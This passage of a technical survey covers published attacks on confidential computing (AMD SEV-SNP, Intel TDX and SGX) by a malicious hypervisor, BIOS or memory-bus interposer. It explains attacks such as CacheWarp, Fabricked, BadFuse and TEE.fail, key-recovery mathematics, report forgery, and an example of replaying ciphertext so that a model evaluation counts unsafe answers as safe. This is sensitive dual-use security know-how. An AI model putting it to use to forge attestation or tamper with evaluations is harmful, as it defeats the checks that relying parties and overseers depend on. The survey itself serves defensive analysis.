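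### Disturbing a virtual machine while it runs

A processor keeps recently changed data in its cache and writes it back to main memory later. AMD's chips have an instruction that empties the cache without writing anything back, and a hypervisor can enable and use it. *CacheWarp*, which Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues reported to AMD in April 2023, uses this instruction to discard selected changes made by a virtual machine. The virtual machine continues with the old values and receives no error, which breaks AMD's promise of freshness. The attacker never needs access to the encrypted memory.

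Making a virtual machine lose one value at the right moment can be enough to reveal a private key. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Fast implementations compute the signature *s* of a message *m* in two halves, one modulo *p* and one modulo *q*, and then combine them. If an attacker corrupts only the half computed modulo *q*, then *s*ᵉ − *m* (where *e* is the public exponent) is still a multiple of *p* but not of *q*, so its greatest common divisor with *N* is *p*. Dividing *N* by *p* gives *q*. Zhang and colleagues used this method to recover a full private key from a protected virtual machine within 6 seconds. They succeeded 90 per cent of the time even without stepping through the virtual machine one instruction at a time.

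They also took over whole programs. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to on the stack, a region of memory. If that write is lost, the function returns to where an earlier call was made, and the program uses the function's result as if it came from the earlier call. The researchers used this to log in to a virtual machine without a password, then attacked `sudo`, the program that grants administrator rights, to gain full control. They built both attacks on SEV-ES, SEV-SNP's predecessor, where a virtual machine's activity is easier to follow, and repeated only the RSA attack on SEV-SNP. The flaw is the same, so there is little reason to think the others would fail there.

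Intel's chips disable the instruction while SGX is active. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TDX is safe from CacheWarp too, because it relies on an SGX enclave to sign its quotes. AMD promised new microcode and firmware for the Zen 3 generation of its server chips, the first to support SEV-SNP. (AMD numbers its processor designs Zen 1 to Zen 5, and sells the server versions under the name EPYC.)

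*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the stack pointer, the number a processor uses to keep track of the end of the stack. AMD's cores have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up this tracking. The hypervisor can use an undocumented control bit to interfere with the circuit and shift the stack pointer inside a protected virtual machine, so that a program reads the wrong data or jumps to the wrong place. The attacker has to run code on the same core as the virtual machine, which is possible only with hyperthreading switched on. The Hacker News reports that the flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5, and that the researchers recovered a 2048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature. They also got past password prompts and ran their own code in the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system.

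AMD can repair flaws like these because they lie in its hardware, but Heckler exploits interrupts, which a virtual machine needs in order to work. An operating system responds to an interrupt by running a short routine called a handler, and some handlers change values that the interrupted program goes on to use. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) had a malicious hypervisor send interrupts that trigger such handlers, which broke both the confidentiality and the integrity of confidential VMs. The attack applies to TDX as well as SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes it together with WeSee, a related attack by the same group.

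Much of the defence therefore has to come from the guest, the software inside the virtual machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recommends using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to isolate one part of the guest from the rest.

A 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues lets a malicious host add code to a guest's kernel without changing the measurement taken at start-up. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe its hardware, and these can include small programs for the guest's kernel to run. The measurement doesn't cover the tables, so the attestation report still shows the value the relying party expects. A relying party that reads the guest's source code should check how the guest handles these tables.

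### Corrupting the reverse map table at start-up

Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 target the PSP's view of memory. Three of them strike while it is setting up the RMP.

RMPocalypse was the first. While the PSP fills in the table, it sets up two barriers to keep the main cores from writing to that memory. Schlüter and Shinde found that the barriers were incomplete, so the hypervisor could still change entries. A single corrupted entry was enough to defeat SEV-SNP's guarantees. They used the flaw to turn on debug mode, forge attestation reports, insert code into a virtual machine and return its registers to an earlier state. The attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD learned of it in February 2025 and, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, published its bulletin on 13 October.

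Fabricked, made public in April 2026, misroutes the PSP's writes without tampering with the barriers. A modern AMD processor consists of several pieces of silicon connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The BIOS sets the rules for devices and is then supposed to lock them. Schlüter and colleagues found that the PSP never checked whether the rules were locked, and that the network applied the device rules to the PSP's requests first, even when those requests were meant for main memory.

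A malicious BIOS can leave the routing rules unlocked, which lets the hypervisor divert the PSP's writes while it sets up the RMP. The PSP finishes as if setup had succeeded, but the actual table still contains its initial zeros. The attacker needs control of the BIOS and the hypervisor, but does not need to open the server. AMD's threat model includes both forms of control.

The researchers then turned on debug mode in a running virtual machine. They could overwrite the encrypted context page but could not choose what it would decrypt to. Any change to the encrypted block scrambles its contents, giving the debug bit an even chance of being on, so the attack should take two attempts on average. In 1,006 experiments, it took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, with a maximum of 21 attempts. The virtual machine can't detect failed attempts, so the attacker can keep trying until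 one succeeds.

Forging a report is even easier because it requires no guessing. The PSP measures a virtual machine only once, at launch, and stores the measurement in the context page. The operator starts an unmodified virtual machine and copies its encrypted measurement. The operator then starts a modified one and, just before it requests a report, overwrites its measurement with the copy. The forgery worked every time. BadRAM, an earlier attack that tampers with memory modules, forged reports in a similar way.

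A report forged like this is harder to deal with than one signed with a stolen key. With SGX, attackers extracted the key and signed false statements elsewhere, so a relying party could hope to revoke it. Here the PSP itself signs the false statement on the genuine machine, with a key that never leaked. The certificates are valid and the patch level is the machine's real one, so even a relying party that recognises the individual chip would notice nothing unusual.

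*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs only control of the hypervisor. The PSP, AMD's security processor, shares memory with the main cores, and each has to read the other's latest changes, including those still in a cache. Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that stops the PSP from checking the main cores' caches. The PSP then reads outdated data from main memory, and a main core can later overwrite what the PSP has written. This let them alter the context page and read and write a virtual machine's memory. The attack succeeded every time and worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. TDX has no equivalent weakness because it doesn't depend on a separate security processor.

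In November 2026, after AMD's repairs, a team at ETH Zurich that included some of the people behind Fabricked and RMPocalypse published another attack, Mior. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior redirects the PSP's writes during start-up, as Fabricked does, but uses a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked doesn't address. The writes go to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls, so part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, remains empty. The team chose a graphics card because it believes that the PSP reads its entries back to check them, and a card can return the expected values.

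Mior turned on debug mode and gave access to a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts across two series of tests. In another test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS, as well as a card in the server. An operator that runs AI models on GPUs can easily meet these requirements. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They suspect that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable, but they had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machines on which they could change the BIOS.

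These attacks exploit the same design weakness. The context page is encrypted but has no integrity check of its own, so every new way around the RMP exposes it to tampering. So far, AMD has fixed these bypasses one at a time. An integrity check on the page would make a corrupted RMP less useful to an attacker, but one who can write to the RMP could still tamper with the virtual machine's other pages.

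### Taking over the trusted firmware

A more direct attack replaces the code that enforces the rules, such as the microcode. A processor should load only microcode that its maker has signed, but on 3 February 2025 Google's security researchers disclosed that AMD's chips checked these signatures improperly. According to an AMD statement quoted by SecurityWeek, someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of an SEV-SNP guest.

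According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD had a fix on 17 December, and the two companies waited seven more weeks before disclosing the flaw publicly so that AMD's customers could install the fix. Some machines also needed new SEV firmware. AMD says that a guest can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is active, so a relying party can require it.

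Such a requirement works only if a machine with old firmware cannot sign a report that claims new firmware. Early versions of SEV failed here. Each chip had one fixed signing key, so an operator could reinstall a vulnerable version, steal the key and claim any version it liked. SEV-SNP derives a different key for each version. In simplified form, the chip holds a secret root seed *S*₂₅₅ and computes

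*S*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*S*ᵢ)

as often as necessary, where *H* is a hash function. Firmware with version number *v* receives only *S*ᵥ, from which the chip derives the signing key. Nobody can run a hash backwards. Whoever steals *S*₅ from old firmware can compute *S*₄ and everything below it, but not *S*₆. A relying party that demands version 6 is safe from the thief, unless the thief has the root seed, from which all the others follow.

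Buhren and colleagues reached the root seed in 2021 with an attack they called "One Glitch to Rule Them All". According to Shen and Qin's summary, the researchers opened the server and disturbed the PSP's power supply as the PSP checked its firmware's signature. The PSP skipped the check and ran their firmware, which they had labelled with the highest possible version number. They extracted root secrets from Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips this way. AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks, but a dishonest operator needs to succeed only once per chip.

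In May 2026 Shen and Qin published a software-only way to get the same seed on AMD's Zen 3 server chips, code-named Milan. Their first step, MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorised code on the PSP. On these chips AMD signs the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted contents, so an attacker who tampers with the decryption key can make a validly signed file decrypt into something else. The check on that key doesn't prevent this, because it depends on a secret that is identical in every Milan chip.

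AMD had already dealt with this flaw in 2021, and AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* states that the attack is impossible on firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onwards. Shen and Qin agree that the newer firmware lacks the flaw but point out that an operator can reinstall the old one, because the vulnerable start-up code is a permanent part of the chip. AMD's answer is enough for an owner who wants to keep others from tampering with a server, but it does not help a relying party who distrusts the owner. The chain of hashes protected the relying party, because code running on the oldest firmware gets only the oldest key.

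The second step, BadFuse, removes that protection. The chip stores its root seed in fuses, tiny switches that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. After start-up the hardware blocks reads of these fuses, but AMD failed to block writes. Writing a 1 changes the chip's derived keys only if the fuse was 0, so the attacker can discover all 256 bits of the seed one by one. The paper also describes a second method, which makes the chip accept the attacker's firmware signing key in place of AMD's.

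With the seed, an attacker can sign reports that list any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet. Shen and Qin told AMD about BadFuse on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

That reasoning is weak. The earlier flaw seemed tolerable because the seed was out of reach, but BadFuse shows that attackers can obtain it. No later update can help a chip whose seed has leaked, because every future key comes from the same seed. BadFuse is a preprint and tested one model, the EPYC 7413, but its code is public, so others can check the result. It also found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips verify the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack. Until AMD says more, a relying party with a choice should not accept reports from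 Milan servers whose operator it has reason to distrust.

Intel's trusted firmware has also had flaws. One that became public in February 2026 was in TDX's live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. Migration is delicate because the virtual machine's memory, registers and security settings must pass through an untrusted host, and the TDX module on the destination server must restore them exactly. An evaluation that runs on a single server does not need live migration.

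### Reading what the processor leaves behind

The most damaging attacks on SGX read leftover data inside the processor, and AMD's confidential VMs have a similar problem. In July 2025 AMD disclosed a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in which the timing of instructions can leak data. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google built on these flaws in Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior.

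In the Skyfall attack, a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By the time the processor notices the failure, it has already loaded part of the virtual machine's saved state into the cache. The processor doesn't clean up as it would after a normal run, so the hypervisor can infer the leftover data from timing. The Hacker News reports that researchers used Skyfall to recover the contents of a virtual machine's registers and a disk-encryption key.

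For the second result, the researchers got the key by changing the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers, which an attacker could not do to a customer's machine. They say that a real attacker would use SEV-Step, an existing tool that lets a hypervisor advance a virtual machine in tiny steps and stop it at the right instruction. This is plausible, since attackers froze SGX enclaves in much the same way, but the researchers did not demonstrate it.

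Shen and Qin list other attacks in which the hypervisor extracts a virtual machine's cryptographic secrets from the processor's performance counters and power readings, or watches for repeated values in encrypted memory. AMD's recent chips can hide both the counters and the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the Mior attack worked even with the encrypted memory hidden.

### What AMD has patched, and when

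The table covers Heckler and the attacks on AMD's chips. "Hypervisor" means control of the host's privileged software.

| Attack | Access needed | Processors tested or listed as affected | What the attacker can do | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Glitch (2021) | Physical, with the server open | Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Take root secrets, forge reports | Outside AMD's threat model |
| CacheWarp (2023) | Hypervisor | Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Undo writes, and through that read secrets and take control | Microcode and firmware for Zen 3 |
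| Heckler (2024) | Hypervisor | SEV-SNP and TDX machines | Read and change data | Defences in the guest's software |
| Microcode signature flaw (2025) | Host administrator | Zen 1 to Zen 4 | Read and change data | December 2024 |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Hypervisor | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Read, write, forge reports | Yes; bulletin of October 2025 |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Take control, and through that read and write | July and October 2025 |
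| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5; patches also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Read, write, forge reports | November and December 2025 |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 3 (EPYC 7413) | Take the root seed, forge reports for any version | None; AMD sees no need |
| Staleus (August 2026) | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Read and write | November and December 2025 |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a card such as a GPU | Zen 5 (EPYC 9135) | Read, write, forge reports | SEV firmware of August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
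| Skyfall (November 2026) | Hypervisor | EPYC server chips | Read registers and some memory | Microcode of August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD's severity scores are a poor guide to this list, and a relying party that acted only on high scores would have ignored both StackWarp and Fabricked. AMD rates flaws on CVSS, an industry scale from 0 to 10. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp 3.2 on one version of the scale and 4.6 on a newer one, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked 5.9. Both record no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers extracted a private key with StackWarp, and Fabricked lets an attacker read all of a virtual machine's memory.

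The bulletin on Fabricked gives the minimum firmware version that an attestation report should show for each processor. A relying party that checks for these versions will reject unpatched machines unless the operator can forge the reported version, which BadFuse makes possible on Milan.

The timing still favours the operator. AMD released its fixes for the main server chips between 26 November and 15 December 2025 but didn't publish the bulletin until 14 April 2026. The delay gave honest operators four months to install the update, but a dishonest operator could use that time to compare the old and new firmware, work out what AMD had changed, and attack a server it had chosen not to patch. During that time, a relying party that depended on AMD's public bulletins had no notice that it should demand a newer version.

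Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own disclosure. Cloud providers must learn of a flaw before their customers do, because they install the patches, but in confidential computing the provider may be the attacker. The researchers told only AMD and let it decide whom to inform. The Mior and Skyfall attacks became public in November 2026, while server makers were still waiting for some of the platform firmware.

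## Why does memory encryption not stop an attacker on the memory bus?

Data travels between a server's processor and its separate memory modules along wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts whatever a TEE sends along these wires. An attacker with physical access can fit an interposer, a device that reads or alters the traffic, between the processor and a memory module.

The encryption in current servers works well against a thief who copies the memory once, for example by removing the modules after the power goes off, but much less well against someone who watches the same memory over time or writes to it. This is because Intel and AMD chose encryption that is fast and can cover any amount of memory, but lacks the integrity and freshness protection that early SGX provided.

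### The counter tree of early SGX

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes Intel's original design, which assumes that an attacker can read, change and replay anything in the memory modules. For each 64-byte line of data, the processor keeps a version counter that changes with every write and does not repeat. It also keeps an authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The encryption depends on the line's address and counter, so writing the same value twice produces two different ciphertexts. The tag depends on the ciphertext, address and counter, so an altered line no longer matches its tag.

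Counters and tags alone do not prevent replay, because they are also stored in ordinary memory. An attacker could save a line with its counter and tag, wait until the program overwrites the line, and then restore all three, which would still match each other.

Intel therefore protected the counters with a tree. The processor stores them in groups of eight and gives each group a tag that depends on another counter, one level up. It groups and tags those higher counters the same way, up to a 4-kilobyte top level inside the chip. If an attacker restores an old group of counters along with its old tag, the check fails because the counter above it has changed. Restoring that counter as well only moves the mismatch up one level, and the attacker cannot reach the top level. This structure is usually called a hash tree or Merkle tree, although Intel built it from counters and tags.

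If a check fails, the processor blocks all access to memory and the machine hangs until someone restarts it. The restart also generates new keys. A guessed tag has one chance in 2⁵⁶ of being right. Gueron estimated that a forger with a purpose-built machine would need about two million years to succeed.

### Why Intel gave up the tree

The tree uses extra memory bandwidth because the processor has to fetch more than the requested data. A fully checked read fetches six lines from memory: the data, its tag, its counter and three levels of the tree. The processor keeps recently used counters in a small cache, which can reduce this to two lines. Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5 per cent, and 14 per cent at worst, for a program that plays Go. That program fitted entirely inside the protected memory, but most server applications would not.

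The protected region was 128 MB by default and could be at most 256 MB. All enclaves on a machine had to share it (Wilke, 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*). The counters, tags and tree took about a quarter of the space, which left 96 MB of the default region for programs. The compressed language model in *Attestable Audits* has 8 billion 4-bit weights, which take up 4 GB. An enclave could have run the model only by constantly moving pieces of it in and out of the protected region.

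A larger region needs a taller tree. With eight branches at each node and the same 4 KB on the chip, protecting 512 GB would take four more levels, so a fully checked read would fetch ten lines instead of six. Keeping the tree at its original height would require about 16 MB of on-chip storage for the top level alone.

In *SecDDR*, Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues propose a protection against replay that slows programs less than an integrity tree does. It ran within 1 per cent of the speed of encryption alone. It was 18.8 per cent faster on average than a system with a tree, and up to 190 per cent faster, even though that tree had 64 branches at each node to keep it short. An auditor might accept the tree's slowdown for a single evaluation, but Intel was designing its server version of SGX for large cloud applications that run all day.

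Intel dropped the tree in that version, which appeared in 2021. Intel says the tree "doesn't expand easily" and that the new encryption allows 512 GB of enclave memory per processor, or 1 TB on a server with two processors. The per-processor limit is 2,000 times the old maximum.

### Encryption that depends only on the address

The replacement is AES-XTS, a way of using the AES cipher that was already common for encrypting disks. It works on blocks of 16 bytes, and we can write it as

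*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

where *P* is the data, *a* its address in physical memory, *K* the secret key and *C* the resulting ciphertext. TDX uses AES-XTS too, and AMD's SEV-SNP uses AES-XEX, a close relative with the same properties. Wilke gives AMD's version as

*E*(*K*, *a*, *P*) = AES*ₖ*(*P* ⊕ *T*(*a*)) ⊕ *T*(*a*)

Here ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and *T*(*a*), called the tweak, is a secret value that the processor derives from the address. The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. However, the processor generates *K* and the secrets used to compute *T* in advance and keeps them unchanged while the program runs. The formula has no counter, so only *P* can change from one write to the next at a given address, which makes the encryption deterministic.

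Suppose a program grades a model's answers one at a time and writes each grade to address 100, with 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The ciphertexts below are invented and shorter than real ones.

| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 (safe) | 7C |
| 2 | 100 | 1 (safe) | 7C |
| 3 | 100 | 0 (unsafe) | E1 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 (safe) | 7C |
| 5 | 200 | 1 (safe) | 35 |

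Someone who watches address 100 can see that the first, second and fourth grades are equal and the third is different. If they know from another source that the first answer was graded safe, they can work out the other grades without the key.

An attacker who can also write to memory can change a grade. After the third write, the attacker replaces E1 with the old ciphertext 7C. When the program reads the grade back, the processor decrypts 7C to 1, and the program counts an unsafe answer as safe. Copying 35 from address 200 would not work, because it decrypts to nonsense at address 100. The processor would not report an error in either case, because the encryption does not include a check on the decrypted data.

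In practice the attack is harder, because a value a program has just written usually stays in the processor's cache for a while. An attacker on the bus sees only what leaves the chip and can change only what the processor later reads from memory.

Later attacks on the bus exploit these two weaknesses. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker watches for repeated ciphertexts, while in Battering RAM and DDRop, the attacker interferes with what the processor reads or writes.

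Replay can also undermine attestation. Gueron warned in 2016 that without replay protection, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its memory, load the genuine enclave and then overwrite parts of its memory with the recording. The processor would run the forged code while reporting the genuine enclave's measurement. SEV-SNP and TDX make this attack harder by giving each virtual machine its own key, so one machine's ciphertext doesn't decrypt correctly under another's key, although a virtual machine's own old data still does under its own.

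To compensate for the weaker encryption, the chip makers restrict which software can reach a TEE's memory. Server SGX and TDX return a fixed value when outside software tries to read that memory. SEV-SNP blocks outside writes but, in its original form, lets the hypervisor read the ciphertext. The processor enforces these rules on software, so they don't stop an interposer, which can access the memory without going through the processor.

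In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel writes that AES-XTS offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. Intel says it stated this limit in 2021, and it does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. This is consistent with Intel's threat model, but it makes whoever controls the building responsible for securing the bus.

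### What TDX's integrity modes detect

TDX has two kinds of integrity protection, logical and cryptographic. Both store extra information in spare error-correction bits in server memory.

Logical integrity uses one bit for each 64-byte line to record whether the line belongs to a confidential VM. The processor sets the bit when a confidential VM writes the line and clears it when other software does. If a confidential VM reads a line whose bit is clear, the processor raises an error and the TDX module eventually shuts the VM down. This check detects a hypervisor that overwrites protected memory, but it doesn't verify the line's contents. A device on the bus can therefore change the ciphertext without causing an error, as long as it leaves the bit unchanged.

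Cryptographic integrity, which Intel (2026) lists as a separate version of its memory encryption, adds a 28-bit authentication code to each line of memory. An attacker who alters the ciphertext cannot compute the matching code, so the check detects the change even if it came from a device on the bus. A guessed code has about a 1 in 268 million chance of being correct, and a failed check permanently disables that part of memory, so the attacker cannot keep guessing.

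Neither mode provides freshness, so an attacker who saves a line together with its spare bits can put both back later without being detected. The ownership bit will still mark the line as belonging to a confidential VM, and the 28-bit code will still match because the processor computed it for that ciphertext. To detect the replay, the processor would need a record of the latest version somewhere the attacker cannot change it, as early SGX had in its on-chip counters. Wilke points out that TDX instead keeps its codes in the same memory as the data.

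Cryptographic integrity also leaves repeated values visible, because it adds an integrity code without changing the encryption. It still makes some bus attacks harder. Intel says it can help against methods like Battering RAM, which make two addresses point to the same memory. Intel offers it on fifth-generation Xeon server processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores, but it is optional, so a relying party has to find out whether a server uses it.

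The table compares the schemes against an attacker on the bus.

| Scheme | Hides repeated values | Detects altered ciphertext | Detects old ciphertext | Protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 256 MB, including the tree |
| Server SGX | No | No | No | 512 GB per processor |
| SEV-SNP | No | No | No | No set limit |
| TDX, logical integrity | No | No | No | No set limit |
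| TDX, cryptographic integrity | No | Yes | No | No set limit |

### How software first exploited visible ciphertext

CipherLeaks, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, was the first attack to exploit repeated ciphertexts. It needed no interposer because AMD let the hypervisor read a virtual machine's encrypted memory. Wilke describes how it worked.

Whenever a confidential VM returns control to the hypervisor, the processor saves its registers in a part of memory called the save area. The save area stays at the same physical address for the VM's lifetime, so a given register value always produces the same ciphertext there. The researchers knew the code of the VM's start-up firmware, which is usually public, so they could work out what certain registers contained at certain moments. They recorded the ciphertext at those moments and built a dictionary that maps ciphertext to register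 values. For one important register, the dictionary covered every number from 0 to 128.

They then attacked OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Its code for RSA and ECDSA digital signatures processed the secret key in small pieces and passed each piece through that register. The researchers used page faults to interrupt the virtual machine at the right moments and looked up each piece in their dictionary.

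Constant-time code, the usual defence against side channels, does not prevent this kind of leak. Such code often has to swap two values or leave them in place, depending on a bit of the key. It writes to both memory locations either way, so an attacker cannot learn the bit from the addresses. However, an attacker who can see the ciphertexts can tell whether the contents changed, and so learn the bit.

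AMD responded with firmware that mixes a random number into the register values before encrypting the save area. This fixed the original attack, but Li and colleagues then showed that Linux itself saves a program's registers at predictable places elsewhere in memory. AMD's fix did not cover those places, and AMD could not easily extend it to memory whose use depends on the program. Another group built a tool to find vulnerable code and found more than 200 places in three cryptographic libraries. Programmers can add randomness to their own data, but Wilke reports that one automated method made cryptographic code 2.4 to 17.5 times slower on average, depending on the level of security.

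AMD's broader defense is Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. When Wilke finished his thesis in December 2024, AMD's specification mentioned the feature without explaining it. Ciphertext Hiding brings AMD closer to Intel's approach of preventing software from reading ciphertext. But the encryption remains deterministic, so an attacker on the memory bus can still see the same patterns.

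### Copying a neural network from ciphertext patterns

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *HyperTheft* that visible ciphertext leaks information about a neural network's weights. A network repeatedly writes intermediate results to the same addresses, and how often two successive results are equal depends partly on its weights. Neural networks had seemed safe from most side channels because they perform the same sequence of calculations whatever their weights are.

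These patterns don't contain enough information to work out each weight, and even a few wrong weights can ruin a network. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to turn a record of ciphertext patterns into weights for a new model that does the same job as the victim's. They trained it on models of their own, which took about seven and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. The attacker has to know what type of input the victim's model takes, such as photographs or chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. The attacker can copy a model that chooses between two classes after observing it run just once.

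The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and report accuracies between 77 and 97 per cent, against 90 to 98 per cent for the original classifiers. However, their results also show that a small copy of a ten-class image classifier reached only 68 to 73 per cent. Combining the votes of 21 such copies, all made from the same recordings, raised accuracy to between 91 and 94 per cent.

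This is still far from stealing a large language model. The attacked models were mostly small image classifiers, and for the largest, a vision transformer, the researchers protected and attacked only some of the layers. For the smaller models, they simulated recording the ciphertexts because their intended tool did not yet work with AMD's latest firmware. The attack also produces a functional copy, whose weights, and therefore hash, differ from the original's.

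A developer that owns the server already has the weights, so it gains nothing from this attack. The attack is a greater concern for a developer that rents a server, and a related attack is a concern for evaluators. Wilke reports that Yuan and another group of colleagues used ciphertext patterns to reconstruct images and videos that a protected network was processing. The results looked the same as the originals. An operator who could do this might be able to read a secret test set, at least if it consists of images.

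### Membuster and the address wires

The counters in early SGX hid repeated values but not addresses. The memory bus carries data on one group of wires and addresses on another, and ordinary memory modules need the address unencrypted to find the data. Gueron says that an attacker can learn which lines a program writes and when, and that preventing this was not an aim of the design.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes Membuster, an attack that exploits the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus. The researchers fitted an interposer to a machine with an SGX processor, recorded the addresses and analysed them afterwards. They tested the attack on Hunspell, a spell checker, and Memcached, a program that stores data for quick retrieval. Both programs use different parts of memory for different words or entries, so the addresses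 reveal what the user has typed or looked up. The researchers recovered most of the sensitive data with high accuracy from a single uninterrupted run.

Membuster reveals memory accesses much as the page-fault attacks of 2015 did, but by 64-byte line instead of 4-kilobyte page. It misses many accesses, because those the processor can serve from its cache never reach the bus. The researchers used their control of the operating system to make more of the useful accesses visible, and compared the incomplete record with the patterns they expected from known words.

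Most defences against the earlier attacks don't stop an attack on the memory bus. Some detect an unusual number of interruptions, but Membuster doesn't interrupt the enclave. Others divide the cache so that programs cannot observe each other, but a device outside the chip can still observe the bus. A program can protect itself by making its memory accesses independent of its secrets, but Lee and colleagues say this is slow. Encrypting the addresses would require memory modules that can decrypt them.

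The $170,000 often given as the cost of Membuster was the purchase price of one commercial signal analyser, which records what the interposer picks up. With extra storage, it could record for more than an hour. Lee and colleagues also found two less capable analysers for rent, at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. They considered the cost manageable for a motivated attacker and named employees of cloud providers among the likely attackers. A company that runs a data centre already has the physical access that AMD's threat model treats as an obstacle, and could easily afford a month's rent.

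## What can an attacker learn by listening to the memory bus?

An attacker who records the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory can work out the keys that sign the server's attestation reports. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated this in October 2025 with two attacks. WireTap broke Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the newer memory in current servers, and breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as well as SGX.

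Both attacks use a passive interposer, which reads the traffic without changing it. They exploit deterministic encryption and do not break the AES cipher. An attacker who knows a value's ciphertext at one address can recognise the value when that ciphertext appears there again.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Processors tested | Intel Xeon, third generation | Intel Xeon, fifth generation; AMD Zen 5 |
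| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Physical, plus control of the system software | Physical, plus control of the system software |
| Effort to get the Intel key | Under 45 minutes | One signing operation |
| Keys obtained | The key that signs SGX quotes | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

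The WireTap and TEE.fail papers both passed peer review. The Purdue group Boilermakers' Applied Research in Cryptography lists WireTap at ACM CCS 2025 and TEE.fail at IEEE S&P 2026, two leading security conferences. The chip makers don't dispute the results, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers compromised encrypted data on a running server.

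### The equipment and the access

The WireTap researchers placed their interposer between the processor and a memory module and connected it to a logic analyser, an instrument that records fast digital signals. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, anyone can build such an interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the entire setup at about $1,000.

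*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its costs with the $170,000 usually quoted for Membuster, a figure it calls a vast overestimate. The comparison slightly exaggerates the fall in cost, since Lee and colleagues had also found cheaper analysers to rent for Membuster. But a hobbyist can now afford the attack, and the new attacks read the data on the bus, whereas Membuster read only the addresses.

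WireTap also slowed the memory bus, which makes the traffic easier to record with cheap equipment. Whoever configures the server can do this, and a relying party would not learn of it because the attestation report does not give the memory speed. WireTap suggests enforcing higher bus speeds as one defence.

The attacker needs both physical access and control of the system software, which must keep emptying the cache so that the enclave has to fetch its data over the bus. The operator has both, while a burglar in a data centre would lack control of the software and a remote hacker would lack physical access. The Hacker News points out that someone could also plant the interposer in the supply chain, before the server reaches its owner, but that person would still need to control the server's software and get the recordings out.

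### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a signing key

An attacker can recognise a ciphertext only by comparing it with a list of known ones. A 16-byte block can hold 2¹²⁸ different values, which is too many to list. The attack works when the program picks from a small set of values that the attacker already knows, as code that signs messages often does.

Intel's quoting enclave on these servers signs with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. The signer has a permanent private key *x* and chooses a new random number *k* for every signature. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

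*s* · *k* = *h* + *r* · *x* (mod *q*)

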